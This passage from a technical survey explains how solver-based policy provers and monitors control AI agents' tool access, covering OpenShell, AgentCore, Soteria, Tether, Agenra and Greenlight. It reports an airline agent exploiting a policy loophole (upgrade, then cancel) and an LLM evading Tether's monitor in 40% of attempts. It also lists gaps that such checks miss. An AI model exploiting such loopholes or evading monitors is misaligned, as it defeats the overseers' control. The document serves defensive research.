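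OpenShell approves the change automatically only if there are no new findings and an administrator has turned on automatic approval. A request with any finding goes to a reviewer. For example, if curl can already send GET requests to GitHub with a token and the agent asks for PUT as well, the prover reports that the change adds PUT.

Progent also uses Z3 to compare an agent's updated policy with the old one, and it requires approval for every expansion. That rule would not help OpenShell, because an agent that has just been blocked nearly always needs an expansion, so nearly every update would need approval. OpenShell's four categories separate the expansions that need a reviewer from those that don't.

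OpenShell's design proposal argues that the prover should report only what access a change adds, because the same write request may be normal for one task and suspicious in another. The prover therefore doesn't rate how serious a finding is. People or an LLM reviewer can then judge whether the added access suits the task. The agent also explains why it wants the access, but a confused or compromised agent could understate what its rule allows, so its explanation can't replace the prover's result.

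An agent shouldn't be able to hide a change from the prover. OpenShell reserves a group of rule names for the access that comes with attached services. If an agent could use one of those names, OpenShell might merge the agent's new rule into an existing one, and the prover would not see the addition separately. OpenShell therefore rejects proposals that use reserved names when the agent submits them.

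In NVIDIA's demonstration, an agent first asks to read a public file without a credential, and OpenShell approves the rule in about a second. The agent then asks to write a file to GitHub with a credential. The prover reports new access, so the request waits for approval. In a run on May 28, the whole process took about 73 seconds. The demonstration's script approved the write, so the run showed that the mechanism works but not whether people make good decisions with the prover's findings. The software's automated tests confirm that each category blocks automatic approval, but they don't measure how many requests from real agents would pass, or how many of those a careful reviewer would have rejected.

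### What automatic approval can miss

The proposal calls a change with no new findings "provably safe under the model". The qualifier "under the model" matters because the four categories don't cover every way a change can be harmful.

Three of them concern credentials. A rule that lets a program contact a new public server without a credential produces no finding, so OpenShell can approve the rule automatically. This is convenient when the agent needs to read public documentation, but a connection to a public server can carry private data out of the sandbox. The prover's original question about data leaving was meant to address this risk.

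The categories also ignore paths. Suppose an agent may use PUT on one folder of a company's repository and asks to use it on another. The program, server, port and method are the same, so none of the four findings applies, even though a reviewer might have wanted to keep the agent out of the second folder.

The prover reports only new findings, so problems in the original policy don't block later changes. A team that starts with a very broad policy will therefore see fewer findings than a team that starts with a narrow one. The May proposal reduced this problem for GitHub by changing the default access from read-write to read-only, so an agent now has to request permission to write.

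Some errors take up the reviewer's time but don't give the agent unsafe access. The approval check records whether a credential exists for a server but not what the credential permits. If the agent asks for PUT and its token is read-only, the prover still reports a finding, although GitHub would refuse the write. Automatic approval is off by default, and OpenShell treats an unrecognized setting as off. When another developer pointed out that someone could type "autom" instead of "auto" without noticing, zredlined changed the software to reject the misspelled value.

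### A ceiling on permissions

A stricter method checks every proposed policy against a fixed maximum policy, much like AutoCedar's ceilings. zredlined's *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (2026) tested this idea in June. The prototype uses Z3 to search for an action that the proposed policy allows but the maximum policy doesn't, where an action is described by its program, server, port, method, path and connection type.

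Suppose a company's maximum lets curl read anything in the company's own repositories on GitHub. An agent asks to read the `docs` folder of every repository. With the shared conditions on the program, server and port left out, the query is:

```
proposed:  method = GET and path matches /repos/*/docs/**
maximum:   method = GET and path matches /repos/acme/**

find an action where "proposed" is true and "maximum" is false
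```

The single star stands for one folder name. Z3 could return the path `/repos/other/docs/guide`, which lies outside the company's repositories. If the agent asks only for `/repos/acme/docs/**`, no requested path lies outside them, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and the request is within the limit.

A solver is more useful for this check than for the four categories. An ordinary program can compare two short lists of servers and methods, but the patterns in this check match infinitely many paths. The prototype translates the patterns into regular expressions for Z3.

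The type of connection also affects the comparison. Permission to open an uninspected connection covers every web request that the program could send through it, but a maximum that allows only inspected requests doesn't cover a proposal for an uninspected connection.

The prototype can also score how much access a change adds to the current policy. Adding an exact path scores low, adding a pattern scores higher, and replacing inspected requests with an uninspected connection scores highest. A company could approve low-scoring changes automatically. However, the scores measure how broad the access is, so a change that adds a single exact path would score low even if that path leads to the company's most sensitive file.

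In June, the prototype couldn't handle deny rules, limits on IP address ranges, or controls for MCP tools, among other features. The supervisor can enforce rules on MCP traffic, so the policy language covered more than the prover did. When the prototype meets one of these features, it returns "Unsupported" and doesn't approve the change. This is safer than the registry's failure because the software can detect an unsupported feature in the policy, but it can't tell from the policy that a program's description is incomplete.

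By October, the policy prover's stated purpose had become checking permissions against the maximum an organization allows. NVIDIA (2026) lists the prover as one of OpenShell's four main components, along with the sandbox, the supervisor and the Gateway. According to the product page, the prover can show that "modeled permissions" stay within a boundary or find a specific action that exceeds it.

OpenShell is still a young project. In November, CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, accepted it at the "Sandbox" level, which is for experimental projects not yet widely tested in production.

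### Why OpenShell is moving to Cedar

OpenShell's policies use YAML, a general text format for settings, so its developers had to write their own translation into formulas. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) connects this work to earlier proofs about the kind of AWS cloud policies that Zelkova analyzes. In November, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced that OpenShell would adopt Cedar for its sandbox policies because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, whose decisions depend on earlier events.

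Decidable policy comparison is useful for automatic approval and for ceilings on what a policy can allow. Cedar's "implies" analysis checks whether a proposed policy stays within such a ceiling, and Torlak has proved the analysis sound and complete. Cedar's symbolic compiler also handles forbid rules, which the June prototype didn't support.

The GitHub documentation rule could look like this in Cedar:

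```
permit (principal == Program::"/usr/bin/gh",
        action == Action::"PUT",
        resource == Server::"api.github.com:443")
when { context.path like "/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/*" };
```

This is one possible design, and OpenShell's schema may use other names. In Cedar, one star matches any text, including slashes, so it corresponds to the two stars in the original rule. If a converter copied the single star from `/repos/*/docs/**` unchanged, that star could match several folder names in a row, and the new rule would allow more paths than the old one. An analyst could use a solver to check that both rules match the same paths.

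Cedar's proofs won't cover the registry. No Cedar rule includes the fact that a program can upload files through a protocol the supervisor can't inspect, so someone still has to supply it. The proofs also treat a path as text, while the server determines which file that text refers to. If the supervisor and the server interpret an unusual path differently, the agent could reach a file the rule was meant to exclude.

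Raman lists further work on the prover and temporal policies as the next steps. Several other improvements were postponed in the May proposal, including distinguishing read-only credentials from those that allow writing, supporting MCP, and having an LLM review the requests the prover flags. The move to Cedar may also change which solver OpenShell relies on, because Cedar's own tools use cvc5.

### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

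AWS made Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available in March 2026. A developer attaches a set of policies to an AgentCore gateway. They can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in plain English and have the service draft the Cedar code.

When someone adds a policy, the service first checks it against a schema that describes the gateway's tools and their arguments. It then analyzes the new policy together with the existing ones and reports rules that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy. A permit rule with the condition `amount <= 100 || amount > 100` would be too broad because it allows every refund. The analysis has to include the existing policies because rules can conflict, like the two rules that together blocked every refund for gold customers.

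These checks are the same for every policy, so they can't detect when a rule differs from what the shop wants. If someone writing the refund rule types 1000 instead of 100, the rule still allows some refunds and denies others, so none of the three problems applies. The shop can catch this mistake before uploading the policy by using the open-source Cedar Analysis tools to check the rule against the real limit.

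The developer chooses one of two validation modes for each new policy. The default, `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, rejects the policy if the analysis finds any problem. The other, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, runs the analysis but saves the policy anyway. The second mode is useful while the tools are still changing and for deliberately extreme rules. The emergency switch that AWS recommends, a forbid rule with no conditions, blocks every call, so the default mode would presumably reject it. A team that expects to need the switch should test it in advance. Scripts that always use the second mode to avoid such rejections also let accidental errors through.

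A separate setting controls whether the gateway enforces its decisions. In `ENFORCE` mode, it blocks the calls that the policies deny, while in `LOG_ONLY` mode it records its decisions but lets those calls through. The logs can reveal that a refund limit was set to $1,000 instead of $100, if the agent pays a refund between those amounts and someone notices.

Google offers a similar check for policies in its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a framework that uses Z3 to prove properties of CEL expressions, and argues that this matters more when an AI agent writes the policy, because the agent may overfit the policy to the existing tests. The policy would then pass every test but fail on other inputs in production. A proof covers those inputs too, provided someone has stated the right property.

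AgentCore's analysis also depends on how developers describe their tools. The schema lists each tool's name and arguments but not everything that the tool does. If a tool for looking up orders also marks each order as reviewed, a policy that permits only lookups still lets the agent make that change. OpenShell's registry is meant to include such effects in the proof, but this only works if every program is described correctly. AgentCore doesn't require that work, so the shop has to review the tools' code separately.

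AWS and NVIDIA describe checks that run on real policies in working software, which is stronger evidence of practicality than a laboratory prototype. Neither company's account includes measurements showing that incidents fell. An organization could use AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY` mode to help collect part of that evidence. It could record the calls that its policies would have blocked, have people decide which were really harmful, and compare the results for policies written with and without solver analysis.

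## Checking sequences of tool calls

The shop's gateway lets the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. If a customer asks for ten refunds of $100 each, the gateway allows all ten, because each one is within the limit. AgentCore's refund example has the same gap. The request that AWS shows contains the caller's identity, the order number and the amount, but nothing about earlier refunds.

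Tool calls that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may need to read customers' private files to find an address, and to send email to answer questions. With both permissions, it can email the contents of a private file to a stranger.

*Soteria* reports a real sequence of this kind from the airline tasks in τ²-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one booking to business class and then canceled it. The policy doesn't permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit.

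A Cedar rule can enforce a daily refund limit if the shop's program puts the day's total in the context. But Cedar's analysis treats that total as an unknown number, so it can't prove anything about how the total grows. To prove that a day's refunds stay within the limit, the analyst has to describe how each call changes the total.

### Adding a running total

Suppose the shop wants to pay each customer at most $500 a day in unapproved refunds. The analyst writes down a state, its starting value, the rule for allowing a call, the effect of an allowed call, and the outcome to avoid:

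```
state:     total (refunded to this customer today)
start:     total = 0
allowed:   1 ≤ amount ≤ 100
update:    total' = total + amount
bad:       total > 500
```

Here `total'` is the total after the call. A denied call leaves the total unchanged.

To search all sequences of six refunds, a program gives each refund its own variable and adds them up. This Z3 program tries sequences of one to six refunds:

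```python
from z3 import *

s = Solver()
total = 0
for n in range(1, 7):
    amount = Int(f'amount_{n}')
    s.add(amount >= 1, amount <= 100)
    total = total + amount
    s.push()
    s.add(total > 500)
    print(n, s.check())   # unsat for 1 to 5, sat for 6
    s.pop()
```

Five refunds can't exceed $500, so the first five answers are "unsatisfiable". The sixth is "satisfiable", and Z3's model could be five refunds of $100 and one of $1. This method is called bounded model checking. It finds real violations, but an analyst who stopped at five calls would have missed this one.

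The shop can fix the policy by adding the condition `total + amount <= 500`. Searching longer sequences would then never find a violation, but it couldn't prove that none exists. To prove this, the analyst needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every allowed call. Here the invariant is "total ≤ 500". It holds at the start because the total is 0, and the new condition keeps it true after each refund. The solver only has to check the start and one step, because the invariant then holds after any number of refunds by induction.

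Finding an invariant can take more thought. Suppose the shop instead limits each customer to five refunds a day and keeps a count. The total still can't exceed $500, but the solver rejects "total ≤ 500" as an invariant with this counterexample:

```
before:   total = 500, count = 0
call:     amount = 100
after:    total = 600, count = 1
```

No real day reaches the first line, because a count of 0 means that the shop has paid nothing. The solver can choose it because the proposed invariant says nothing about the count. The analyst can add the missing connection, which is that the total is at most 100 times the count:

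```python
total, count, amount = Ints('total count amount')

def inv(t, c):
    return And(t <= 100 * c, c <= 5)

s = Solver()
s.add(inv(total, count))                        # true before
s.add(amount >= 1, amount <= 100, count < 5)    # call allowed
s.add(Not(inv(total + amount, count + 1)))      # false after
print(s.check())                                # unsat
```

The new invariant holds at the start, and every allowed refund preserves it. It also implies that the total is at most $500. A failed induction step doesn't prove that a policy is wrong, since the analyst may only need a stronger invariant.

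Both methods assume that the gateway handles one call at a time. If the total is $450 and two requests for $50 arrive together, a gateway that checks both before updating the total will allow both, and the customer will receive $550.

### When the search becomes too hard

If the solver can decide the formulas for a single call, it can also decide a search up to a fixed number of calls, because the search produces a longer formula of the same kind. But the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. The 15 tools that *Soteria* lists for the airline tasks can form about 577 billion sequences of ten calls, even before counting arguments. The solver can rule out many sequences at once, but it may still run out of time.

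For some policies, checking sequences of tool calls up to a modest length is enough to prove that the policy holds for sequences of any length. Suppose the state consists of 20 yes-or-no flags, such as "has read a private file", and no call ever switches a flag back to "no". Calls that change no flag can be left out, so any state the agent can reach takes at most 20 calls. A search of all sequences up to that length therefore checks every reachable state.

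Without a bound, the problem can be undecidable. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky showed that a program with two counters can simulate any other program if the counters have no upper limit and it can raise them, lower them and test them for zero. Turing had proved that no procedure can always determine whether a program stops, so none can always determine whether a policy with such counters can reach a bad state. Limiting the counters to 64 bits makes the problem decidable in principle, but two of them have 2¹²⁸ combinations of values.

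Complicated arithmetic can make a solver fail sooner. AWS has a service that checks LLMs' written answers, and its help page *Address failed automated reasoning tests* lists `TOO_COMPLEX` as a possible result. Common causes include nonlinear arithmetic, such as multiplying two variables, and policies with too many interacting rules.

Three research systems from 2026 deal with these limits in different ways. Soteria verifies an LLM's plan for a single task. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run shell commands. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for permissions that an agent can use up.

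| System | State carried between calls | What the main proof covers | Proof tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | log of calls, and where each value came from | every path through one plan | Dafny, which uses Z3 |
| Tether | secrecy labels on files and on the agent | sequences of any length under one policy | Lean |
| Agenra | permissions used so far, and addresses looked up | whether a policy change preserves old workflows | Lean |

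### Verifying a plan before it runs

In Soteria, the LLM writes its plan as a small program that can branch but can't loop. Every path through the plan therefore ends, and a verifier can follow each one. Soteria gives the plan to Dafny, a program verifier, which translates the checks into formulas and has Z3 solve them. Each step of the plan has a time limit of 10 seconds.

During verification, Soteria keeps a log for each tool that the rules mention. An entry contains the step number, the arguments and the result. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm that a customer hasn't flown any part of a booking before canceling it. In terms of the logs, the rule is:

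```
for every cancellation c there is a flight check f with
    step(f) < step(c)
    booking(f) = booking(c)
    result(f) = "not flown"
```

In an example from the paper, the LLM's plan looks up a booking, confirms that it is less than a day old and cancels it. The log of flight checks is empty at the end of that path, so the rule fails. Soteria sends the LLM an error message that names the rule. The LLM then revises the plan and can retry up to eight times.

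Verifying a plan can also enforce rules that require a later action. One such rule, for file-handling tasks, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gateway that blocks bad calls can't make the agent perform a missing read, but Dafny can check that every path through the plan that writes a file also reads it back.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each real call against the same rules. The monitor evaluates the rules directly on the actual history, without Z3.

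Agents using Soteria never broke the formal rules in tests of four LLMs on 207 airline, retail and file-handling tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, adding Soteria to an agent that had no guardrail raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 52% to 88% for airline tasks and from 46.5% to 90.4% for retail tasks.

Much of the improvement came from parts of Soteria other than the solver. For GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 and raised success from 44% to 46%. For Gemini 3 Flash, verifying the plans left success unchanged at 32%. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers added the monitor. Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as GPT-5.4-mini without a guardrail. In five repeated runs with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%. That difference is too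 small to show that Soteria was better.

### Following data through shell commands

A coding agent can run any command or script, and the text of a command may not show which files it will read. Tether therefore runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records its actions and holds its network requests. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

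Each file has a label of Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. A copy gets the label of the original, or a higher one if its new folder requires it. The agent also has a label, which rises to the highest level of anything it has read. Sistla and colleagues illustrate the labels with three commands:

```
upload report.txt                   allowed
copy   inventory.csv to report.txt  allowed
upload report.txt                   denied
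```

The two upload calls are identical, but by the second one the report contains the company's sensitive inventory. A single flag for "has handled private data" would also block the second upload, but it would block uploads of unrelated public files as well. Separate labels allow those uploads to continue.

The proofs use induction, as in the refund example. Tether classifies everything a command does into 11 kinds of action. One invariant is that the agent's label never reaches Secret. Only reading local data and receiving data from the network can raise that label, and the policy allows either one only when the data is at most Sensitive. So if the label is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it is still at most Sensitive afterward. A label that starts at or below Sensitive therefore never reaches Secret, however long the agent works.

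Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy of 24 rules. An LLM wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, though the researchers note that Z3 could have done this instead.

In tests on recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model, along with 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses an LLM to review commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode also received Tether's policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

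The perfect score excludes runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether can't yet follow in detail, and attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as putting malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Between 22% and 28% of the runs in the two benchmarks require an understanding of the content. The researchers also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so it might block more harmless work elsewhere.

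The Lean proofs start from the list of actions that Tether records, so they can't help if that list is wrong. Early versions missed hard links, which give one file several names. An LLM told to evade the monitor succeeded in 40% of its attempts at first, and in none after two rounds of fixes.

### Permissions that run out

A limit on the number of calls can make a policy change behave in unexpected ways. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao give the example of an agent with two permissions:

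```
1   delete B, once
2   delete A, once
```

Suppose an agent has two permissions, "delete B, once" followed by "delete A, once". The gateway uses the first permission that fits and still has a use left, so the agent can delete A and then B. If someone changes the first permission to "delete A or B, once", deleting A uses up that permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The change breaks a legitimate workflow, even though it seems only to add access. It also lets the agent delete A twice. Comparing the old and new policies one request at a time would miss both effects.

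A better rule for choosing which permission to use can't always solve the problem. If one permission allows deleting A or B and another allows deleting A or C, a request to delete A has to use up one of them, and the gateway can't predict whether the agent will need to delete B or C next.

Agenra can prove that a policy change preserves every old workflow, using induction over both policies at once. It pairs the usage counts under the old policy with those under the new one. Lean checks that whenever the old policy allows a call, the new policy does too, and that the resulting counts are still a valid pair.

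Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test their method. The method certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real quota increase from an open-source application. The test set is small, and the researchers wrote it themselves, so real changes may be harder to certify.

A change that preserves existing workflows can still be unsafe. In one example, an agent may send a report to Alice only once. Raising the limit to two preserves every old workflow but allows a second send, so the developer has to check the one-send rule separately.

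Agenra counts a call before the tool runs and doesn't restore the permission if the tool fails. This is the safer choice for refunds, because a payment service might pay the customer and then lose its connection before confirming. If the gateway restored the permission, a retry could pay the customer twice. But after a genuine failure, the agent may need a new permission to try again.

### AWS Greenlight

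*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the launch of AWS Greenlight on December 1. This commercial service, still in preview, combines several of the methods above.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Greenlight checks policies for AI agents. An LLM drafts the policies from materials the company selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. It denies access to every tool and network destination that the company hasn't approved.

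CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on how this differs from AgentCore's existing policies. Before the rules take effect, a solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for a path that breaks a rule. The rules can also depend on what has already happened in the task. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the service looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. Permission to read private files and send email would be such a combination.

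The AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents, enforces the approved policies, so the agent can't change them. Strands Box uses Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. Sistla and colleagues, who wrote before Greenlight's launch, list Dogwood as offering no proofs about whole sequences, and Greenlight's search seems to fill that gap. They also note that Dogwood records events but doesn't label files, so a rule can track data through only a fixed number of copies. Greenlight policies in Strands Box may have the same limit.

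Dickson praises AWS's documentation for stating what each result assumes. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the error. For the shop, the running total could be too low if the refund tool paid a customer but reported a failure.

Greenlight also uses only the facts stated in a rule or a tool call, so it can't determine who is a manager unless a rule or call includes that information. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a limit for "Gold" customers might not apply to "gold" ones. The permission check covers only the gateway and the running agent that the user names, so it doesn't rule out access through another gateway.

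Some checks end without a verdict, like a solver's "unknown", and the documentation lists which ones can.

### From English to logic

In IEEE Spectrum's article on Greenlight, the computer scientist André Platzer says that we can never be sure a translation from English into logic is correct. Dickson similarly writes in CBINEWS that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

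Rules about sequences give a translator more chances to make mistakes. For example, the rule "refund each customer at most $500 a day" has two readings. If "a day" means a calendar day, the total resets at midnight, so a customer can receive $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 two minutes later. If it means any 24-hour period, the gateway blocks the second refund. A solver could prove that either version enforces its own limit, but only the shop knows which limit it wanted.

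Some instructions have no exact translation. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, tells CBINEWS that a finance department can set a refund limit, but that an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

AWS addresses this by letting people inspect a rule's effects. Before a team accepts a change, Greenlight lists the scenarios and recorded calls the change would block, Pogorelec reports. An employee who can't read logic can still recognize a legitimate refund in that list. Like Yu and colleagues' replays, the list mainly reveals rules that are too strict.

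A list of blocked calls can't show that the calendar-day version of the refund limit might be too loose, because that version would block none of the recorded refunds around midnight. If no customer had received refunds on both sides of midnight, the records couldn't distinguish the two versions. A solver could search for a sequence that one version allows and the other blocks, but someone would first have to think of both versions.

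Records can also contain bad behavior that nobody noticed. After deployment, Greenlight can propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity, and a team decides whether to approve them. The airline agent's upgrade and cancellation would appear in those records as two successful calls. An LLM could easily draft a rule that permits them, and the team would have to recognize the loophole.
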